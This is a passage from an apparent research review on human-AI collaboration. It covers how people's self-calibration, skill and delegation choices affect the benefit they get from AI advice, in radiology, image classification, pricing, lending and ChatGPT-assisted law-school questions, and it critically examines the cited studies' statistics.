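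They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's opinion with their own properly, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist working alone.

### Skill does not reliably predict who benefits

An average effect near zero can hide large differences between people. In the same experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tried to predict which ones would, using data on 140 of the radiologists and 15 possible findings, such as fluid around the lungs or a broken rib.

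Years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists benefited. Less skilled radiologists did not reliably gain more than skilled ones, which contradicts a common assumption about AI and differs from what Caplin and colleagues found with faces. Radiologists who were better without help were generally still better with it.

Yu and colleagues also used the same cases to measure both a radiologist's skill and the gain from AI. Each extra point of error without help then appeared to go with about 0.36 points more improvement, a highly significant result. This was the shared-score problem again, and the relation was no longer significant when the researchers used separate cases for the two measurements.

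The AI's own errors mattered far more. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI help reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points on average when the AI's prediction was less than 20 points from the specialists' view, but increased them by about 17 points when the prediction was more than 80 points away. Such large AI errors were rare (371 of more than 175,000 predictions), but they show that trained professionals also follow bad advice.

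### Looking at skill and calibration together

Yu and colleagues did not look at how well the radiologists judged their own accuracy. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), one of the age experiment's researchers, used data from all 227 radiologists to test whether the pattern from that experiment held for them too.

The radiologists had read too few cases for Martin to set half aside for measuring skill. Instead, for each patient, Martin calculated a radiologist's accuracy and calibration from their unaided readings of all the other patients, then compared these with the gain from AI on that patient. This gave 8,500 radiologist-patient pairs.

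Less accurate radiologists gained more from AI help, as did better-calibrated ones. Accuracy one standard deviation higher was associated with a gain 0.685 points smaller (p = 0.005), and calibration one standard deviation better was associated with a gain 0.493 points larger (p = 0.026).

These are small amounts. The radiologists were right on 90.1% of the findings without AI and 90.6% with it, a mean gain of only 0.52 points. With 15 findings per patient, an extra 0.493 points means one more correct judgement for about every 13 or 14 patients. That could still be worthwhile for a hospital that reads many X-rays, but a calibration test would be of little help in deciding whether a particular radiologist should use the AI.

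The two effects also appeared clearly only when Martin analyzed them together. On its own, calibration showed no relation to the gain (−0.009, p = 0.960). His estimates imply a correlation of about 0.7 between accuracy and calibration, so the more accurate radiologists were usually also better calibrated. They had less room to improve but, if Martin is right, made better use of the advice, and the two tendencies cancelled out. This could explain why skill alone predicted so little. But the result depends on comparing equally accurate radiologists with different calibration, and the high correlation means that their calibration differed relatively little.

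Martin's supplement reports 16 versions of the analysis, some of which are in the table. All 16 point in the same direction, but calibration is significant in only seven.

| Version | Radiologists | Points of gain per standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 227 | +0.493 | 0.026 |
| Every radiologist counts equally | 227 | +0.501 | 0.054 |
| Expected calibration error, reversed so that higher is better | 227 | +0.363 | 0.238 |
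| Net confidence instead of calibration | 227 | −0.343 | 0.121 |
| Different patients with and without AI | 159 | +0.481 | 0.174 |
| Same patients in both conditions, at least two weeks apart | 33 | +0.153 | 0.302 |
| Same patients, always without AI first | 35 | +0.812 | 0.009 |
| Subsample of 140 | 140 | +0.337 | 0.246 |

Net confidence is the measure most relevant to overestimation. Overconfident radiologists seemed to gain less from AI help, but the result was not significant. Martin also did not separate cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, so the analysis cannot show whether overconfident radiologists rejected correct advice.

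The subsample of 140 was an attempt to match the people Yu and colleagues had studied, and neither accuracy nor calibration was significant in it. Their study left out the 35 radiologists who read every case first without the AI and later with it. That arrangement gave the largest estimate of the experiment's three, and the only one that was significant by itself, but it mixes the effect of AI with the effect of a second look. Well-calibrated radiologists may just be better at knowing which first answers to reconsider.

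Skill and confidence are also harder to separate here than in the age experiment. A confident radiologist may gain less from the AI because they are more skilled than their results on a limited number of cases suggest. Every radiologist worked with the AI at some point, so there was no group without it for comparison. Martin could instead test whether, among radiologists with the same measured accuracy, the more confident ones are more accurate on further cases without AI.

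Martin did not register the analysis in advance, and it changed between versions. In June 2026, he called the study a replication and used only the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without AI. The November version includes all 227 radiologists and no longer has "replication" in its title. Agarwal and colleagues already cite his work as showing that better-calibrated radiologists gain more, but these results don't support so firm a claim.

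### Measured, not assigned

Researchers did not assign calibration at random in either the age experiment or the radiology experiment. The extra 1.4 points in the age experiment is therefore a difference between two groups of people who may also differ in other ways.

Caplin and colleagues offered participants an optional explanation of what it means for an AI to be calibrated. A conscientious person might read it and so use the AI's percentages well, and might also be careful with their own. That person would be well calibrated and gain a lot from the AI, even if their calibration didn't cause the gain. Distrust of computers could have a similar effect if it is more common among people who are very sure of themselves.

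Martin states that his estimates do not show what would happen if a radiologist's calibration changed. INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), a press release about the age experiment from the journal's publisher, is less careful. It says self-awareness "determines" who benefits most and suggests combining AI tools with calibration training. That may be good advice, but the experiment trained nobody, and studies that randomly assigned people to have their confidence corrected have not yet separated the effect of better self-knowledge from that of practice at the task.

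A newer experiment, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), may offer a way to do so. In it, 300 novices judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. They first made 100 practice judgements and were shown the right answers. They then made more judgements and saw the predictions of an AI that was right 94% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned people to see these predictions in different forms. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy justified. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were often close to certain, and a third saw only the AI's answers.

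When the novices later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated. Their calibration error, on a scale where zero is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, mainly because they gave fewer extreme answers. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. The cautious display therefore improved calibration without noticeably improving accuracy more than in the other groups, which Ma and colleagues' feedback had not done.

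*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* tested people only without AI, so it does not show whether they would then use advice better. Researchers could find out by adding a final stage in which everyone receives help from the same new AI. If better calibration makes people use AI well, the group that saw the cautious probabilities should gain the most. Researchers would also have to ask participants how accurate they expect the new AI to be, because seeing cautious probabilities might make that group trust the next AI less.

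## Sorting images: why people hand the wrong cases to AI

In most of the experiments so far, people saw the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. When people delegate, they hand over a whole case without seeing that answer, as when an insurer sends some claims to software and keeps the rest for its staff. They can't reconsider in response to a surprising answer, so they need to be able to tell in advance which cases they would get wrong.

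### Two ways to share 100 images

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019; journal version 2022), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested delegation with 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. Online workers matched each photograph to one of ten labels and earned 5 cents for each right answer. The AI, an image classifier, got 77 of the 100 right.

The researchers randomly assigned 449 people to three groups. People in one group could click a button to delegate an image to the AI. They knew how accurate the AI was but never saw its answers, and they earned 5 cents for each correct classification, whether it was theirs or the AI's. The other two groups classified every image themselves.

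One of these groups was the baseline for people working alone. Afterward, the researchers paired each person in the other group with the AI to calculate what would happen if the AI did the delegating. The AI's answer counted if its confidence was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. Otherwise, the person's answer counted.

| Who classified the images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
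| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |

People who could delegate did not do significantly better than people working alone, and they would have scored higher by handing every image to the AI. The AI gained 10 points by delegating to people, and only three of the 146 pairs scored lower than the AI alone. But the people in the pairs had classified both easy and hard images, so the result does not show how well people would do if they received only the images the AI was unsure of.

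### Why the choice of images matters more than the number

Fügener and colleagues calculated that accuracy would reach 89.9% if every image went to whichever of the two, the person or the AI, could classify it correctly. People alone missed about 28 of every 100 images, so the AI must have been right on about 18 of those, or 64%. The AI was right on about 82% of the images that people got right, so images that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the AI.

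Suppose a person who would get 72 of the 100 images right hands over 20 to an AI with these success rates.

| The 20 images handed over | Right among the 80 kept | Right among the 20 handed over | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 58 | 15 | 73 |
| All ones the person would miss | 72 | 13 | 85 |
| All ones the person would get right | 52 | 16 | 68 |

The totals differ by up to 17 images, even though the person hands over the same number each time and may correctly expect to get 72 right alone. So someone can judge their average accuracy correctly and still misuse AI.

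Overestimating one's average accuracy does less harm here than misjudging which images one would miss. People get 72 of 100 images right on their own, and the AI gets 77, so those who cannot tell which images they would miss gain only 5 points by handing over all 100. If they knew exactly which 28 they would miss, they could reach 90 by handing over only those. Someone who is too sure of most answers may make both errors, handing over too few images as well as the wrong ones.

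### Did people refuse to delegate, or choose badly?

People might delegate badly because they do not want to use the AI, lack a good rule for when to use it, or do not know which images they would get wrong. In a second experiment, Fügener and colleagues asked 453 people to rate their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised a second group to delegate every image they rated below 4, and the computer applied that rule for a third group.

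| | Free choice | Advised to follow the rule | Rule applied automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images delegated | 13.1% | 34.2% | 33.5% |
| Accuracy | 74.8% | 76.7% | 77.5% |

The advice more than doubled delegation, so people were not firmly opposed to using the AI. Even without advice, they delegated more often when they felt less certain. Yet automatic delegation raised accuracy by less than 3 points and did no better than giving the AI every image. People in that group could not choose whether to follow the rule, so the most likely cause of the poor result is that their certainty ratings did not reliably predict which images they would get wrong.

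The certainty ratings were unreliable mainly for hard images. Among the 59 images that at least 70% of people working alone got right, people felt more certain about the easier ones. Among the other 41, average certainty had no detectable relation to how many people got the image right. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people delegated badly because they did not recognize what they didn't know.

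People were not completely unaware, however. Those who delegated freely got 43% of the images they kept right when their certainty was 1, 52% when it was 2, 68% when it was 3 and 87% when it was 4. (Some of this rise may reflect differences between people, since those who felt more certain may also have been better at the task.)

The results also allow a rough estimate of how well people chose which images to delegate. People working alone in the first experiment scored 71.7%. Delegating a third of the images at random would raise that to about 73.5%, and choosing perfectly would raise it to about 89%. The group with automatic delegation reached 77.5%, about a quarter of the way from random to perfect choice.

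Reluctance to delegate may still have played a part. People with a free choice delegated far fewer images than the rule would have sent to the AI, so they apparently kept many they were unsure of. On hard images, people with automatic delegation rated their certainty about 0.4 points higher than those with a free choice. Fügener and colleagues suggest that some may have claimed certainty in order to keep images. If so, the ratings under automatic delegation understate how well people could judge their own accuracy.

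A later experiment tested whether feedback would help. After each image, 141 people saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one, while 148 others saw none of these. The two groups delegated almost equally often (12.4% and 12.0%) and were almost equally accurate (54.4% and 53.4%). This is only weak evidence that feedback fails, because half the people in each group delegated at most one image out of 100, and Fügener and colleagues ran the experiment during the pandemic, when they say online workers were more careless.

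When the AI chooses which cases to delegate, people don't need to judge their own accuracy, but the AI must be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Fügener and colleagues' AI could still do this when they blurred the images. Working alone, its accuracy fell to 54% and people's was 48%, but together they reached about 63% when the AI delegated every image on which its confidence was below 50%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, across a broad set of tasks, the AI was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 81% of the time. On adversarial safety tasks, the figure was about 50%, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

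### Explaining how the AI reasons

If poor self-knowledge causes poor delegation, people who know themselves better should delegate better. *Know Thyself* (2024) found this correlation, according to *Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025). To test whether the link is causal, von Zahn and colleagues tried to change people's self-knowledge by showing a randomly chosen group how an AI reasons.

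In their first experiment, 149 German real estate agents each estimated the listing prices of four apartments or delegated them to an AI. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10% of the real price. Some agents first saw charts of how features such as living space and year of construction affected the AI's predictions. Nobody learned how accurate the AI was. The table covers apartments whose details agents saw before deciding whether to delegate.

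| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy agents expected of themselves | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Their real accuracy | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error in the final price | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The explanations lowered agents' confidence without significantly changing their accuracy or their beliefs about the AI's accuracy. The agents delegated more and made much smaller errors. They would have done even better by delegating everything, since the AI's average error was €113,524. Because the agents were so inaccurate, delegating more would help even if they chose which apartments to delegate at random.

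More delegation alone would explain only about €45,000 of the €151,000 fall in the average error. The rest came from smaller errors on both the apartments agents kept and those they delegated, which von Zahn and colleagues attribute mainly to better choices about which ones to delegate. The researchers also had agents decide whether to delegate one apartment before seeing its details. The explanations did not improve agents' own estimates for these apartments, so the agents had probably not just become better at pricing.

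Agents who saw the explanations delegated more apartments in Munich, where housing is expensive. That should have raised the AI's average error in euros on delegated apartments, but the error fell from €130,366 to €91,992. Each agent had only a few randomly chosen apartments, so some of the improvement may have come from one group getting apartments that were easier to price.

The second experiment is more informative about discrimination because people rated their confidence case by case. Von Zahn and colleagues recruited 200 people who worked in finance or insurance and analyzed the 152 who had paid attention. For each of 30 borrowers, participants either predicted whether the borrower had repaid a loan or delegated the prediction to an AI. The researchers used an earlier group's answers to separate the cases that were easier to predict from the harder ones.

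| | Earlier group's accuracy | Confidence without explanations | Confidence with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier loans | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Harder loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |

The explanations increased the difference in confidence between easier and harder loans from about 2 points to 5, but the difference in accuracy was 34 points. Mostly, people became less confident about both kinds of loan. Their overall self-estimates were 4.2 points above their real accuracy, compared with 11.8 points without explanations. Yet judging by the earlier group's results, they were still overconfident by about 15 points on the harder loans and were now underconfident by about 14 points on the easier ones.

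People who saw explanations also delegated slightly better. They handed 59.1% of loans to the AI, compared with 53.5% for the others, and their final accuracy was 66.0% instead of 63.2%. Von Zahn and colleagues conclude that better self-knowledge caused the improvement. The random assignment shows that the explanations helped, but it is weaker evidence that they helped by improving self-knowledge, because explanations can have other effects. In the first experiment, they also raised trust in the AI, and the researchers attributed part of the extra delegation to that increase.

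Confidence fell mainly among people who thought the AI's approach differed from their own. Von Zahn and colleagues infer that explanations work by showing people that they may have missed something. But people rated how similar the approaches were after seeing the explanations, and the researchers compared those who saw a difference with everyone in the group without explanations. People who doubt their own approach may be more likely to say that the AI's is different, so they might have been less confident even without the explanations.

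### Teaching people about AI

Pinski, Adam and Benlian (2023), in *AI Knowledge*, tried general teaching instead. Before classifying eight images, 56 online workers read about the strengths and weaknesses of people and AI, including people's tendency to be overconfident, and summarized what they had read. Another 55 received no teaching. Everyone could delegate any image to an AI.

The teaching raised delegation from 48.2% to 62.3% but did not change how well suited people thought the images were to humans or to AI. Pinski and colleagues concluded that it made people act more consistently on those judgements, but their published estimates do not support this. For each extra point on the seven-point scale for human suitability, delegation was 9.9 percentage points lower among people who received the teaching and 8.2 points lower among the others. For each extra point for AI suitability, it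 was 10.1 points higher among those who received the teaching and 8.5 points higher among the others. Both differences between the groups are far too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size.

In *Artificial Intelligence Literacy*, a dissertation that includes the experiment, Pinski (2024) says the training improved people's delegation decisions and so their performance. The evidence about performance is a correlation across both groups between delegating more and scoring higher. The researchers also deliberately chose hard images, on which people's own answers were right only 28% of the time. People could therefore do well by delegating every image, so the experiment could not show whether teaching helps people choose which ones to delegate.

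The study also could not show whether teaching improved self-knowledge, because the question about suitability concerned humans in general. People did not delegate more because they had become keener on AI, since those who received the teaching were less inclined to use AI in future, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

### Bad delegation without a mistake about oneself

People can also delegate the wrong cases because they misjudge where the AI is strong. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people used the same AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and its accuracy differed between tasks. People who finished one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy started the next with an estimate 3 or 4 points higher. Within each task, they revised their estimates only about half as much as the evidence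 justified.

Others may delegate too much because doing the work themselves takes effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs this effort against the chance of a right answer. In one example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 units from a right answer and loses 6 from a wrong one. Suppose doing the task takes effort worth 2 units, and the worker is too bad at spotting the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile. Doing the task is then worth 2.5 units on average (0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2), while delegating it is worth 3.1 (0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6).

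The worker therefore delegates. In the same illustration, the employer gains 14 units from a right answer, loses 12 from a wrong one and bears a cost equal to 30% of the worker's effort. The employer averages 6.9 units if the worker does the task and 4.9 if the AI does. Correcting the worker's view of their own accuracy would not help, because they already know they are more accurate than the AI.

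## Law school questions with ChatGPT: how using AI changes people's view of their score

People's opinion of their own accuracy can affect how they use AI, and using AI can also change that opinion. Someone who passes a hard test with an AI's help might overlook the AI's errors, or take credit for answers they could not have found alone.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) studied how using ChatGPT changes people's view of their score in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, later published in *Computers in Human Behavior* as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. They concluded that AI improves people's results but leaves them overestimating how well they did, and that the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappears. However, people who worked without AI overestimated their results just as much as those who used it.

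### Two experiments with the same 20 questions

In the first experiment, 246 Americans answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test, the same ones Jansen and colleagues had used. Each question appeared beside a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from 0 (unsure) to 100 (certain). At the end, they estimated how many questions they had solved "using the AI".

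Participants using ChatGPT got 13.0 questions right on average but estimated that they had got 16.5. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, so most people would have lost little by copying it. Jansen's participants, who had no AI, averaged 9.45 and overestimated by only 1.4. AI therefore seemed to have raised people's scores and more than doubled their overestimation.

The second experiment included its own group without AI, and the researchers promised everyone a bonus for guessing close to their real score.

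| | First experiment, with AI | Second experiment, with AI | Second experiment, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Average score out of 20 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average guess | 16.5 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Average overestimate | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers | 82 | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 77 | 83 | 73 |

People with AI scored 3.6 questions higher than those without it and guessed 3.5 higher, so both groups overestimated by about the same amount. The confidence ratings give no sign that AI made people more overconfident either. Average confidence was about 10 points higher with AI, while accuracy was 18 percentage points higher. (The slider did not ask for a probability, so the two scales are not strictly comparable.)

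The people without AI in the second experiment overestimated their scores by 2.5 questions more than Jansen's participants, who had answered the same questions. This difference between two groups without AI is larger than the effect AI seemed to have in the first experiment. Fernandes and colleagues mention that overestimation was slightly greater without AI in their second experiment, but Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, does not.

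The two groups may not be fully comparable. The researchers recruited 250 people for each, then excluded 43 from the group without AI and only 5 from the group with it, mostly for finishing too fast. People who rush may judge their own performance differently from people who don't.

AI did not noticeably change discrimination, which is how well participants' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without it. Both figures are not far above the 50% expected by chance, so participants were poor at telling which answers were wrong with or without ChatGPT.

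### Knowing more about AI

People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both experiments. Someone whose self-rating was one standard deviation above average overestimated their score by roughly 0.7 or 0.8 questions more than the average person. People with higher self-ratings did not score any better. Aalto University calls this a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect and quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

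The correlation does not show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. Participants rated their own knowledge, so those who tend to rate themselves highly would report both more knowledge and a higher score. The correlation is also not a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger pattern, because nobody tested what participants knew about AI. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge this problem with self-reports. The other two parts of the questionnaire, about using AI and appraising it critically, had four correlations with overestimation between them. All four were weaker, and only one was significant.

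### Overestimating the AI

The guess of 16.5 was about accuracy with AI help, which depends heavily on the AI. Before and after the test, participants in the first experiment also estimated how many of the 20 questions they would solve without AI and how many the AI would solve on its own.

| Average estimate in the first experiment | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Their own score with AI | 16.0 | 16.5 |
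| Their own score without AI | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| The AI's score alone | 16.5 | 17.7 |

Participants thought that GPT-4o alone would get about 18 of the 20 questions right, 4 more than it did. A few impossible answers above 20 affect this average, but groups without them also averaged about 18. Anyone who expects the AI to get 18 right and copies most of its answers will expect to score about 17. Much of the participants' apparent overconfidence may therefore come from overestimating ChatGPT.

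Working with the AI did not change how well people thought they would score without it. Their estimate after the test was 11.6, just as high as before it. That was probably about 2 questions too high, judging by the scores of people who worked alone, but it was lower than the 13.6 that people without AI believed they had scored in the second experiment. These figures are evidence against the idea that ChatGPT's help made people think they were better at logic.

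The mistaken beliefs also did little to distort the choice between participants' own answers and the AI's. Participants thought they would get about 12 right alone and the AI would get about 18, when the real figures were about 10 and 14. Under the deferral rule, they should follow the AI with either set of figures. The misjudgments matter more when someone has to decide whether to check the finished work, because a person who expects 3 mistakes in 20 answers will check less carefully than one who expects 7.

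### Did the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappear?

Sorting participants in the first experiment by score still produces the familiar pattern.

| Group | Participants | Average score | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scorers | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| Second group | 59 | 14 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| Third group | 55 | 15 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| Highest scorers | 22 | 16 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

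The lowest scorers overestimated nearly three times as much as the highest, and the difference was statistically significant. It was significant in the second experiment too. The claim that the pattern vanished comes instead from a statistical model:

expected share of right answers = Φ(skill)

expected self-estimate = Φ((skill + b) ÷ σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, so a skill of 0 means getting 50% right and a skill of 1 means getting 84% right. If b is above zero, people tend to overestimate themselves. If σ is above 1, self-estimates rise more slowly than real scores. Fernandes and colleagues say there is a Dunning-Kruger effect only if both conditions hold.

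The best estimates for Jansen's participants, who had no AI, were 0.23 for b and 1.78 for σ. For people with AI in the first experiment, they were 0.45 and 1.01. The second condition therefore failed, and the researchers concluded that AI had eliminated the effect. The next table shows the guesses these estimates imply.

| Real score out of 20 | Expected guess without AI | Expected guess with AI |
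|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| 15 | 13.9 | 17.3 |

According to the model, someone who gets 5 questions right overestimates their score by about 3, with or without AI. Someone who gets 15 right underestimates their score by 1 without AI and overestimates it by 2 with AI. With AI, strong performers therefore overestimated themselves as weak performers already did, while weak performers gained no more insight into their own accuracy.

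The model also cannot test the Dunning-Kruger explanation. It uses one value of σ for everyone in a group, so it cannot represent low scorers having worse insight than high scorers. A σ above 1 would result if people at all levels guessed near a typical score. Jansen and colleagues' own model could test this explanation because the chance of misjudging an answer depended on the score.

In the second experiment, the evidence for a change in the pattern was weaker. The estimate of σ was 1.13 with AI (95% interval 0.93 to 1.36) and 1.53 without it (1.18 to 1.96), so the intervals overlap. In a simpler comparison based on the published correlations, each extra right answer went with 0.71 questions less overestimation without AI and 0.56 less with it. This small difference could easily be due to chance.

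### When everyone copies the same answers

Most participants in the first experiment relied heavily on ChatGPT. When asked how they had used it, 145 of the 246 described trusting it without checking its answers, and about three-quarters of all messages were copies of the questions. As a result, scores were close together, with more than half of the participants scoring 14, 15 or 16 and nobody scoring above 16.

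Suppose one person would get 6 questions right alone and another would get 13. Both copy ChatGPT's answers and score 14, which reflects almost nothing of their own skill. If both guess that they scored 17, each overestimates by 3, so there is no Dunning-Kruger pattern, even if the first person could not have spotted any of the AI's errors and the second could have spotted several.

The small differences among high scorers may not reflect skill either. GPT-4o does not always give the same answer to the same question, so one person who copies its answers may get 14 right and another 16. Comparing their self-estimates mostly tests whether people can tell when the AI happened to give them more correct answers.

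This study did not measure each person's unaided accuracy on separate questions, so it cannot show whether weaker reasoners judge their aided work less well. Fernandes and colleagues accept that AI may have made people "equally skilled yet unaware" instead of eliminating the effect, which is the more plausible reading.

The results also depend on the AI's accuracy. The experiments used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which got only 68% of the questions right. Models have improved a lot since then. If people copied an AI that got 19 of the 20 questions right and still guessed that they had got 17, they would be underestimating their scores, and those scores would be even closer together.

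### Mistaking help for one's own ability

Other research suggests that people can mistake outside help for their own ability. In *Harder Than You Think*, Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021) tested 2,440 online workers on general knowledge, memory for recent events and problem solving across eight experiments. People judged their own ability more accurately when help came after a delay or when they had to choose to receive it.

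A delay before the AI's answer appears lets people find out what they can do alone. If someone tries to remember the capital of Australia, fails, and then sees "Canberra", they know they needed help. If they see the answer along with the question, they may feel that they already knew it. The standard experiment includes this delay, but ordinary use of ChatGPT often does not.

People can also overestimate how much they have learned. Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which 994 students practiced mathematics. Those with an unrestricted GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than a control group during practice but 17% worse on a later test without AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students did not recognize this decline.

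Maier and colleagues found in their own experiment, published in September 2026, that people underestimated what they could do alone. They randomly assigned 704 British adults to practice fractions with or without an AI assistant, which gave hints unless someone asked for the answer. Everyone saw the correct solution after each of ten practice problems. Participants then predicted how many of six new problems they would solve without AI, and took the test.

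People who had practiced without AI got about 3.9 of the 6 right and had predicted about 3.0, an underestimate of 0.93. Those who had used the ordinary assistant got 3.7 right and underestimated by 0.53. Three other groups had the assistant plus a feedback message, a points scheme that rewarded using it less, or both, and they underestimated by 0.55 to 0.68. The differences among the five groups were not significant (p = 0.219).

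That test is not very sensitive to an overall effect of AI because it looks for any difference among five groups. Combining the four groups with AI gives an average underestimate of 0.59 questions, about a third of a question less than without AI. A direct test of this difference would give a p-value of about 0.03. Nobody planned that comparison in advance, so it is only a hint that practicing with AI raised people's opinion of their ability. Because people underestimated their scores on average, a slightly higher opinion would also have been more accurate.

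People in the experiment had much less opportunity to mistake the AI's work for their own than people answering the law school questions did. Nearly a third of those with the ordinary assistant never used it, and on average the group asked for the full answer to only 18% of the practice problems analyzed. They also saw the correct solutions, so they could track their mistakes. A more relevant test would be whether the people who most often asked for full answers overestimated their later scores. Maier and colleagues don't report that comparison, but they have released their data.

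### How an AI's confidence affects its users

People may also become more confident because the AI sounds confident. In *As Confidence Aligns*, 270 people predicted strangers' incomes with an AI that advised some of them, worked with others as an equal partner, and made the decisions for a third group while they supervised. People's confidence shifted toward the AI's, and the shift persisted in the last stage, when they worked alone again.

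Pairs of people who work together influence each other's confidence in the same way. Whether this helps depends on how confident a person is at first. If someone is right 65% of the time but 75% confident, an AI that is 85% confident will move their confidence further from their accuracy, while one that is 60% confident will move it closer. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports that most people in the income experiment were overconfident at first, and that these people became worse calibrated.

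In that November 2026 study of novices judging blood cells, the same tendency improved calibration only among people who saw the AI's overly cautious probabilities. According to the study's fitted curve, when these participants said they were 95% sure, they were right about 70% of the time before seeing the probabilities and about 83% of the time afterward. The groups that saw corrected probabilities or just the AI's answers changed little.

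The people who saw cautious probabilities learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells deserved less certainty. After the researchers adjusted everyone's answers for their overall level of certainty, these people's answers separated cancerous cells from healthy ones only slightly better than before, and they improved no more than people who had never seen a probability from the AI. Copying an AI's level of confidence can therefore reduce overconfidence without helping people pick out their own mistakes.

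It is unclear how far this applies to ChatGPT, which usually explains its answers in prose without giving a probability. Koch cites an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were right. So a chatbot could raise its users' confidence without stating a probability.

### Does AI steepen the Dunning-Kruger curve?

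In the law school experiments, AI narrowed the gap in overestimation between low and high scorers, if it changed the gap at all. Koch argued in March 2026 against the popular claim that AI amplifies the Dunning-Kruger effect by letting people with little skill produce polished work and think they are experts. Amplification would mean that AI increases overestimation most among the least skilled.

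Koch instead proposes "metacognitive decoupling," in which AI improves people's work much more than their understanding. On this account, people judge themselves by their work, so their self-assessment rises as the work improves, and their calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

Koch is right to reject the steeper curve and to distinguish the quality of people's work from their understanding, a difference Bastani's students illustrate well. But the evidence for the rest of Koch's account is weaker. Koch illustrates it with a chart in which the gap between people's real and estimated scores widens with AI, but the second law school experiment found no such widening. People's estimates did rise with their scores, but they were estimating the scores they got using AI, which had improved.

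Koch's central claim is that people come to overrate their own ability because the AI's work is good. But in the first law school experiment, people's estimates of what they could do without AI stayed the same, and the participants in Maier and colleagues' later experiment underestimated themselves. The account allows for such cases, since Koch expects less decoupling when people get outside feedback, as those who practiced fractions did. However, Koch also counts calibration that merely fails to improve as decoupling, which makes the account hard to refute. Koch presents it as a working model and says that the direct evidence covers only a few kinds of task.

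### Whether inflated estimates lead to misuse later

None of these experiments tested whether people who overestimate themselves because they used AI go on to misuse it. The ChatGPT users gave their estimates at the end of the test, and the people who practiced fractions or judged blood cells finished with tests that had no AI.

*As Confidence Aligns* comes closest to testing whether a change in confidence makes people accept or reject later AI advice wrongly. It reports that changes in people's calibration affected how well they and the AI did together, but those effects arose while people were still working with the same AI. In the last stage they worked alone, so the experiment could not show how their changed confidence affected their response to later advice.

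Maier and colleagues found that people who said before practicing that they were less confident with fractions asked the AI for complete answers more often. They also did worse on the test, so their low confidence may have been justified. Another result suggests that people can change how they use AI without becoming better at judging their own ability. After each practice problem, some participants read a short message about how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. These participants asked for complete answers less often and scored about 5 percentage points higher on the test, but their predictions of their scores were not significantly more accurate.

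Research on advice from human experts offers some support for a link between overrating one's knowledge and how one later uses advice. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* reports five studies of how people revise their views on economic issues. Participants normally gave economists' opinions no more weight than the public's. After the researchers made them realize that they knew less than they thought, they moved more toward the economists' views. This happened even when they had overrated their knowledge of something unrelated to economics, so the exercise may have made them humbler in general rather than correcting a particular self-estimate.

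A similar experiment with AI would need two stages. In the first, researchers would give a random half of participants AI help with a set of questions, then ask everyone how accurate they would be alone. In the second, everyone would answer new questions and get advice from a new AI after each initial answer. If AI help inflates people's estimates of their own accuracy, and inflated estimates cause under-reliance, the people who had help should reject more correct advice in the second stage. Researchers would again need to ask how accurate participants expect the new AI to be, because people who overrate AI as much as the ChatGPT users did may accept too much of its advice instead.
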